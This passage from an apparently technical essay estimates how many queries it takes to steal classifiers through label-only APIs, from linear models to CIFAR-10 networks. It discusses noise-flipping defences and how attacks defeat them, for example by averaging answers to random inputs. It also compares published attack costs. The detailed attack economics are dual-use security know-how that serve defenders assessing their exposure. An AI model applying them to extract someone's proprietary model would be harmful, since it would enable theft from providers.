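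The limit of one half applies when there are two labels. With ten, a server could answer wrongly 70% of the time and its most frequent answer would still be correct, as long as it spread the errors evenly. Each wrong label would then come up about 8% of the time and the right one 30%.

### Why the measured cost is lower

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested attacks on a linear classifier over 64 features, with a target geometric error of 0.0001. Without noise, the attack took about 900 queries. With 40% of the answers wrong, it took 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. The noise increased the number of queries by a factor of 41, compared with a factor of 1,960 under the repetition argument.

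The two figures come from different algorithms, so noise alone doesn't explain the factor of 41. The first algorithm approximates the version space, and Chen and colleagues found that such a method fails with even a little noise, because a wrong answer makes it discard the right classifier. The second is their own method, which finds the ratios of the weights one at a time.

Repetition is wasteful because it treats every intermediate answer as final. One wrong majority can ruin the attack, so the attacker has to be almost certain of all 900 labels, and the logarithm pays for that certainty. Chen and colleagues instead keep a probability for every possible direction in each two-dimensional search. Each query splits the total probability in half. For ρ = 0.4, the answer multiplies the probability of the directions that agree with it by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. A wrong answer costs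 the true direction a fifth of its probability, and later answers make up for it. The attacker needs to be confident only about the final direction, so the number of queries is of order

d·(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

with a constant that depends on ρ. In simulations with 1,000 features, this method's error was ten to a thousand times smaller than that of repetition for the same number of queries, with the largest gap at an error rate of 20%.

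The measured attack leaves little room for improvement, since it used less than 1.5 times the minimum number of queries given by the counting argument. A geometric error of 0.0001 requires about 780 bits, so at 0.029 bits per answer, an attack that must work for every direction needs roughly 25,000 queries for 95% confidence.

Chen and colleagues' method assumes that the attacker knows ρ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite another algorithm for error rates that vary between inputs but never exceed ρ. Under suitable traffic, it needs about d·log(1/ε)/(1 − 2ρ)² labels, up to further logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Yang handle varying error rates for general classes by limiting how many queries the learner makes on very noisy inputs.

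Uniform random errors are a poor defence. If the server flips 40% of its answers, a filter's accuracy for honest customers drops from 90% to 58%, while the price of stealing it rises only from nine cents to $3.65.

### Errors that the server repeats

A server can store its answers, or compute each flip from the input itself, so that the same payment always gets the same label. The attacker then learns no more from sending a payment a thousand times than from sending it once. The served answers form a fixed function that probably lies outside the attacker's class, so the errors are now misspecification, with ν about equal to the share of flipped inputs. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with 1/ε², as it did for two models in Kääriäinen's example.

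Stored random errors protect less than this suggests. The attacker can send a payment with a risk of 0.5801 instead of repeating one with 0.5800. The underlying label is almost certainly the same, but the server draws a new flip. *QUEEN* (2024) describes the equivalent for images, where the attacker averages the answers to several altered versions of the same picture. Except very close to the boundary, such small changes give the attacker fresh noise on the same label.

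To prevent it, the server has to give neighbouring inputs the same error. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind for services that predict costs and return the lowest-cost decision. Near a boundary, the server picks at random among the neighbouring decisions and stores one pick for each set of neighbouring decisions, rather than one for each input. Small changes to the input therefore produce the same answer as long as the set stays the same.

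But a server that is consistently wrong over a whole region has in effect switched to a different model. An attacker who wants to sell the same predictions can copy that model, because customers get its answers. The defence then helps only if the new model is harder to copy or the attacker needs f\* itself.

### Errors concentrated at the boundary

Active learners send most of their queries close to the decision boundary, so a provider can put its errors there. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014), in *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, train a distribution of linear classifiers, any of which predicts accurately. The server draws a new one for each query. The classifiers agree far from the boundary and split almost evenly near it.

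Suppose the payment service draws a new threshold for each query from a normal distribution with mean 0.62 and standard deviation 0.01. It almost always flags a payment with a risk of 0.70, but it gets a payment at 0.625 wrong 31% of the time and one at 0.6201 wrong 49.6% of the time. The multiplier 8/(1 − 2ρ)² is 55 for the payment at 0.625 and about 126,000 for the one at 0.6201. The error rate approaches one half as the risk approaches 0.62, so no ρ below one half covers every input, and the repetition proposition gives no finite bound.

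Each time the attacker halves the distance to the threshold, the number of repeats quadruples. The total number of queries therefore grows with the inverse square of the precision instead of logarithmically. An attacker who already knows roughly where the threshold is, and how widely the draws spread, needs about 600 queries near it to locate the mean to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. Locating it to within 0.01 points takes 60,000. Random queries would take about 35 times as many in both cases, so choosing queries still helps, but the advantage no longer grows as the target gets stricter.

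Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their defence on 15 datasets and found that it typically made the geometric error of active attacks ten times larger than a fixed model did, without a notable loss of accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues then tried the defence against query synthesis. On inputs generated by Chen and colleagues' method, the server's answers differed from the original classifier's about half the time. On some inputs they differed more than half the time, so a majority vote would have confirmed the wrong label, and the attacker could not tell which inputs those were. Neither voting nor Chen and colleagues' method recovered the classifier.

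A much simpler passive attack succeeded. The attacker draws random inputs from the unit sphere, multiplies each by its answer (+1 or −1), averages the results, and uses the direction of the average as the copy. Components perpendicular to the classifier's true direction cancel out because the inputs and the noise are symmetric. The component along the true direction remains because the answers are right more often than wrong. The errors have little effect because they fall mostly on inputs near the boundary, which have almost no component in that direction.

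If the random classifiers don't vary too widely, the attack needs order d/ε² queries, up to a logarithm, where ε is the geometric error. The proven constant is about 2,200, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues found they could cut it by a factor of 100 or more. In their experiments, an error of 0.1 took at most about 10,000 queries, and an error of 0.001 took about ten million. Those queries would cost $1 and $1,000, and for uniform traffic the errors correspond to about 97% and 99.97% fidelity. The queries don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them in parallel.

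The defence therefore removes the exponential savings in queries but doesn't prevent extraction. Whether that is enough depends on how accurate a copy the attacker wants. An error of 0.0001, which took 900 queries on an undefended server, would by extrapolation take about a billion queries and cost $100,000, but a copy with 97% fidelity costs a dollar. These figures are upper bounds, and an attacker who models the noise explicitly may need fewer queries.

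### Who else gets the wrong answers

A related defence by Zheng and colleagues, the boundary differentially private layer, randomly flips answers within a band around the boundary. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) reports that with a flip rate of 48%, the copy's utility was about 62% after 1,000 queries, while the server's was about 90%. Since 48% is below one half, the repetition proposition applies if each repeated query gets a fresh flip. The multiplier is then 5,000 times the logarithm, which is large but finite. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that extraction could reach nearly 90% with many queries, and the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) lists the defence as broken by such an attack.

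Honest customers also send inputs near the boundary, so deliberate errors there affect them too. In the random threshold example, about 0.8% of payments get a different answer than they would with a fixed threshold of 0.62, which many providers could accept. With 64 features and uniform inputs on the sphere, the narrow band from the earlier calculation holds about 20% of inputs, so flipping 48% of the answers there makes nearly 10% of all answers wrong. If the errors are drawn anew for each query, a customer who resubmits a borderline payment may get a different decision.

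*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes defences that try to keep answers accurate for customers by distorting them only for inputs that look unlike normal traffic. Chandrasekaran and colleagues were able to distinguish synthesized queries from natural data with statistical tests on every dataset they checked, but they caution that real customers may also send unusual inputs. If such a filter works, the provider should use the pool-based bounds to estimate how many queries an attack needs, because an attacker with a supply of ordinary inputs still gets correct answers.

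## Comparing the bounds with measured extraction costs

For linear classifiers, the best measured attack comes within 10% of the theoretical minimum number of queries. For large neural networks, the formulas overestimate the number of queries needed by a factor of thousands. Kernel methods and decision trees are harder to judge, mostly because the published measurements don't establish how closely the copies match the original models.

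### Linear classifiers

Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a public dataset of handwritten digits with 64 features, then attacked it using only the labels it returned. They used an algorithm published by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang in 2015, which in each round approximates the version space and synthesizes a query that should shrink it quickly. After 900 queries, which would cost nine cents at Amazon's price, the geometric error was at most 0.0001. The algorithm always converged in under two minutes.

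The counting argument from the realizable case gives the minimum number of queries for this target. Victims within 0.0001 of a given copy make up roughly (1/10,000)⁶³ of all directions in 64 dimensions, or about 2⁻⁸⁴¹ in an exact calculation. An attack that works for nearly every victim therefore needs at least 841 queries. (The covering-number bound gave about 780 because it uses balls of twice the radius.) The measured attack used 7% more than the 841-query minimum.

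The table adds a second target, a geometric error of 0.01. The measured figure for this target comes from the method of Chen and colleagues, and the fourth column comes from their guarantee. The last column is calculated by assuming that inputs are spread evenly in all directions and setting the constant to 1.

| Geometric error | Fewest possible | Measured | Guaranteed to be enough | Random queries |
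|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 423 | about 717 | 1,071 | 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 841 | 900 | 1,512 | 2 million |

A provider with a linear classifier can therefore use the formulas for synthesized queries to roughly estimate what extraction would cost. The experiment gave the attacker one unrealistic advantage, because it stopped as soon as the copy was close enough to the true weights, which a real attacker can't see. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried stopping when the copy had stabilized, and got comparable errors and query counts. The nine-cent price is for reaching a given geometric error, not a given fidelity on a provider's own traffic.

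The choice of algorithm greatly affects how many queries an attacker needs. Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack took 1,879 queries on the same digits data and ended with a geometric error of 0.665. That is an angle of about 39°, so the copy would disagree with the victim on 22% of evenly spread inputs. Lowd and Meek didn't design their attack to minimize geometric error, and the number of queries it needs grows as the victim's smallest weight shrinks. A provider who tested its classifier with this attack alone might conclude that nearly 2,000 queries produce only a crude copy, even though another algorithm can produce an almost perfect one with 900.

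### Kernel support vector machines

A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the training examples. The kernel version draws a linear boundary in a transformed feature space, which gives a curved boundary in the original space. With the popular radial-basis kernel, the transformed space has infinitely many dimensions. The VC dimension is then also infinite, so d/ε gives no finite estimate.

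Chandrasekaran and colleagues nevertheless copied such models with between 48 and 1,001 queries. Their attacker starts with a model fitted to a few random inputs. In each round, it generates a batch of random points, queries the one closest to the current copy's boundary, and retrains. The earlier method, by Tramèr and colleagues, looks for points near the victim's boundary by line search, which uses a query at every step.

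| Dataset | Earlier method, queries | Accuracy | New method, queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

They describe this as an improvement of 5 to 224 times. On three of the four datasets, though, the copy made with fewer queries is also worse, so those ratios compare copies of different quality.

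The accuracies probably measure agreement with the victim, because 98% would be implausibly high for true labels on data like Adult, where the decision tree in the same experiments is right only 81% of the time. We can roughly correct for the differences in accuracy by assuming that the new method's disagreement is inversely proportional to the number of queries, as it would be with random querying. On Mushroom, going from 5.5% disagreement to 1.5% would then take 3.7 times as many queries, and the advantage would shrink from 11-fold to 3-fold. On breast cancer it would shrink from 9-fold to about 2-fold, and on diabetes from 5-fold to 1.6-fold. The advantage would shrink less if disagreement fell faster than this. Adult is the only dataset where the new method both uses fewer queries and agrees more with the victim.

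### Decision trees

For decision trees, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used importance-weighted active learning, the method from *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*. The attacker sets the probability of querying an input by comparing the current tree with a variant that gives the input a different label.

They compared this with the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which needs a server that identifies the leaf each input reaches and accepts inputs with missing features. The table's last column follows from the two accuracies, because the disagreement lies between the difference and the sum of the two error rates.

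| Dataset | Path-finding queries | Active-learning queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% | 61% to 99% |
| Steak | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% | 25% to 79% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 76% to 97% |
| GSS happiness | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% | 58% to 99.7% |

On Steak, active learning used a quarter of the queries and produced a copy 21 points more accurate than the victim, so the copy disagrees with the victim on at least 21% of inputs. That might suit a thief who wants a working model, but an attacker looking for the victim's weak spots learns much less from it. On Adult, the accuracies are only a point apart, which is consistent with either an almost perfect copy or one that disagrees with the victim on more than a third of inputs.

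On the two largest problems, the attack needed about 13 times as many queries without leaf identifiers as with them. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the identifiers, because the algorithms also differ.

Existing theory offers little to compare with these figures. The bound on the disagreement coefficient for trees doesn't cover trees that test a feature twice on the same path. For trees over yes-or-no features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour whose query count is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε, but this bound is too loose to give a specific number. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) mentions a 2025 method that reconstructs trees exactly, with a guarantee on the number of queries, but the method needs a server that returns counterfactuals, which are nearby inputs that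 would get a different label. For many other classes of model, nobody has yet worked out how many queries a complete reconstruction takes.

### Neural networks

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The interface returned only labels. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the copy has the same architecture as the victim and the attacker queries images from the victim's training set. The table gives fidelity on 10,000 test images. "Pre-trained" means the victim started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger image set.

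| Queries | SimpleNet, 5 million weights | ResNet-34, 21 million weights | ResNet-34, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 78.7% | 81.8% |
| 5,000 | 73.0% | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 79.9% | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| 20,000 | 86.3% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| 45,000 | 90.6% | 93.5% | 96.8% |

The VC dimension of a network like this is at least on the order of its number of weights. With d = 21 million and a disagreement of ε = 3.2%, d/ε is about 660 million queries, nearly 15,000 times as many as the attack used. Even d·ln(1/ε), the most optimistic formula for active learning, gives about 72 million.

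This doesn't contradict the theory, whose formulas cover the worst victim in the class, one that labels a large set of inputs arbitrarily. With ten categories, 45,000 answers carry at most 150,000 bits, or one bit for every 140 weights, which is too little information for any attack to pick out an arbitrary network of this design. But this victim was trained to recognize objects in photographs, and another network trained on similar photographs will learn mostly the same patterns. Both ResNet copies also started from ImageNet weights, so they had useful visual features before the first query.

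For neural networks, bounds based on the VC dimension neither explain the successful attacks nor rule out attacks that use fewer queries. An estimate of 660 million queries to steal a provider's network would be off by four orders of magnitude.

Replacing d with a smaller "effective" dimension does not make d/ε fit the pre-trained victim, because the required value grows with the number of queries. That value, the number of queries times the measured disagreement, is 182 at 1,000 queries, 727 at 10,000 and 1,422 at 45,000. Over this range, halving the disagreement took about 4.5 times as many queries for the pre-trained victim, 5 times for SimpleNet and 9 times for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. This looks more like the misspecified case, where halving ε quadruples the number of queries, even though ν is zero because each copy has its victim's architecture.

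Part of the reason is that the copies learn the victim's correct answers much more easily than its mistakes. At 45,000 queries, the copy of the pre-trained network reproduced 98% of its correct answers but only 51% of its wrong ones. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the figures were 98% and 21%. Its copy classified 96.7% of the test images correctly, three points more than the victim, but agreed with the victim on only 93.5%.

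Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits the copy's fidelity. This is a useful rule of thumb at these budgets, but not a strict limit. In one of their runs, a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet reached 91.95% fidelity, slightly above SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. If the trend for the pre-trained victim continued, 99% fidelity would take about half a million queries, though extrapolating that far is little more than a guess. The attacker would also need ten times as many suitable images.

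The theory is better at predicting how the choice of hypothesis class affects the copy. A simpler class should produce a better copy when queries are scarce, and a richer class when they are plentiful. When the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a copy using the smaller ResNet-18 reached 82.5% fidelity after 1,000 queries, compared with 78.7% for a ResNet-34 copy. The two were level by 20,000 queries, and the ResNet-34 copy was 0.1 percentage points ahead at 45,000.

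### The attacker's data and the choice of queries

The number of queries needed may depend on the attacker's data, if the number of weights doesn't determine it. *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, by Shafran and colleagues, compared attackers who held different shares of the victim's training inputs. On CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy was 95.5%. An attacker with 10% of the training images trained a copy with 79.2% accuracy, and an attacker with 50% trained a copy with 92.1%. Extra queries on other images helped an attacker with 1% of the data by up to 50%, but helped an attacker with 50% of the data by at most 1.4%.

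The extra queries help only if the victim's answers on unfamiliar inputs reveal something about its behaviour on familiar ones. To test this, Shafran and colleagues built a victim that gave plausible but wrong answers whenever the original network had low confidence. The benefit of unfamiliar inputs mostly disappeared, and some attackers did worse than they would have without those inputs.

They also trained copies on the true labels instead of the victim's answers and got nearly the same accuracy. They therefore see the victim as just a labelling service, and not necessarily the cheapest one. This conclusion applies to a thief who wants accuracy, but not to one who wants fidelity, because the true labels contain none of the victim's mistakes.

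The cost calculation starts from the price of labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images by hand, which is $2,400 at 4 cents each. An attack that synthesizes its inputs with a generator needs about 20 million queries, so it saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. The attack would cost $2,000 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query and $10,000 at Microsoft's $0.0005. An attacker who queries only 3,000 real images breaks even at 80 cents per query.

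The 80-cent break-even price is too high. An attacker with 3,000 images would get a copy much less accurate than the victim, since even 10% of the data gave only 79% accuracy. Someone who already has the images could also have them labelled by hand for $120, which lowers the break-even price to 4 cents. Queries at a hundredth of a cent are still 400 times cheaper than human labels, so whether theft pays depends heavily on what the provider charges. The calculation leaves out the cost of computing, which is high for the 20-million-query attack.

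Oliynyk and colleagues, who measured fidelity, also found that the attacker's data matters. Against the pre-trained victim, a ResNet-18 copy trained on 1,000 of the original images reached 82.7%. The copy reached 74.0% with 45,000 images from an image generator, and 91.8% with 45,000 photographs from CINIC-10, a different dataset with the same ten categories. A provider whose inputs look like public photographs should therefore assume that an attacker without its training data can do almost as well as one who has it.

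The evidence on choosing queries is more mixed. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) studied ordinary image labelling, where the labels come from a dataset instead of a victim. They repeated each experiment 20 times on three datasets, adding 500 labels per round. Active learning alone raised average accuracy by 1% to 4% over random selection. Altering the training images and learning from unlabelled ones raised it by up to 60%, and an attacker can use both techniques without sending extra queries. When Werner and colleagues applied these techniques first, the better active-learning methods still added a small, statistically significant gain.

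An extraction result is consistent with this. In Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison, an attack by Jagielski and colleagues that learned from unlabelled images as well as query responses reached 91.4% fidelity on a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 queries. With the same number of queries, the best label-only attack in *Attackers Can Do Better* reached 84.2%. Some of the gap may exist because the model that Jagielski and colleagues attacked returned probabilities.

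*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes several attacks that choose inputs for which the copy's prediction is uncertain, or on which several copies disagree. It credits one of them, ActiveThief, with higher agreement between the copy and the original for fewer queries. Oliynyk and colleagues tested active learning on their generated images and found that it changed fidelity by between −2.2 and +5.2 percentage points, with the largest gains at 10,000 queries. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries it sometimes lowered fidelity, probably because the first copy was too inaccurate to be useful for selecting informative images.

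The fidelity curves are so flat that gaining a few points can take many more queries. For both ResNet-34 victims, 10,000 images chosen by active learning gave a better copy than all 45,000 images. That is over three quarters fewer queries, although the result may be partly luck. Without active learning, the copy of the pre-trained victim got slightly worse between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so differences of a few points could be chance.

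The measured savings are much smaller than the exponential savings for linear classifiers. This fits the disagreement coefficient analysis, which gives no guaranteed advantage for networks with spare capacity. For a neural network, a provider should expect well-chosen queries to reduce the number of queries needed by a modest factor, and should worry more about what data the attacker has.

### Checks to make on a published query count

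*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorts them by what the attacker knows about the data, the architecture and the outputs. Of the 24 possible combinations, the most common has at most 11 papers and a quarter have none. Most published query counts are therefore not directly comparable, and five things are worth checking before using one.

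**Error measure.** Papers may use "error" to mean accuracy, fidelity or geometric error. Work that recovers a network's weights often uses another measure. For example, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports the largest difference between a true parameter and its recovered value. If a paper gives only accuracies, the calculation in the decision-tree table shows the range of fidelity consistent with them.

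The input distribution matters both for the queries and for testing the copy. An attacker who tests a copy on their own inputs can badly misjudge its fidelity. With generated images, one copy of the pre-trained network scored 97.5% fidelity on the attacker's held-back images but 74.0% on real ones. With CINIC-10, the attacker would have underestimated fidelity, measuring 83.5% for a copy that scored 91.8% on the original data.

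A query count obtained with probabilities or explanations is a poor guide to the count for a service that returns only labels. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, attacked logistic regressions with 68 to 784 features. Attackers who received a counterfactual with each label needed up to 200 times fewer queries than ActiveThief did with labels alone. This isn't surprising for a linear classifier, because the shortest line from an input to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, so a single exact counterfactual in principle determines the whole classifier. The unit of counting can also differ. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, points out that one request for an explanation can trigger many model evaluations on the server, and asks authors to state which they count.

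The measured number of queries depends on whether the attacker knew the victim's architecture and whether the copy started from pre-trained weights. According to the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, papers often omit whether pre-trained weights were used.

Some attacks aim for much more than high fidelity. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) studies the recovery of a network's weights from labels alone. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack until the attacker sees it switch off, which becomes exponentially harder to observe as the network gets deeper. This difficulty doesn't protect against an attacker who would settle for 95% fidelity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes analyses that compare an attacker who wants an identical copy with an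 ideal one who already knows the victim. These analyses yield a ratio, which must be multiplied by the ideal attacker's query count to give the number of queries needed.

Even with the right target, the published number may be a query limit that the experimenters fixed in advance, and the copy may have stopped improving long before they reached it. *SoK* recommends that authors publish fidelity as a curve against the number of queries, which lets a provider read off the count for the fidelity it cares about. For the pre-trained ResNet-34, 90% fidelity took 5,000 queries and 95% took 20,000, while 45,000 were not enough for 97%.
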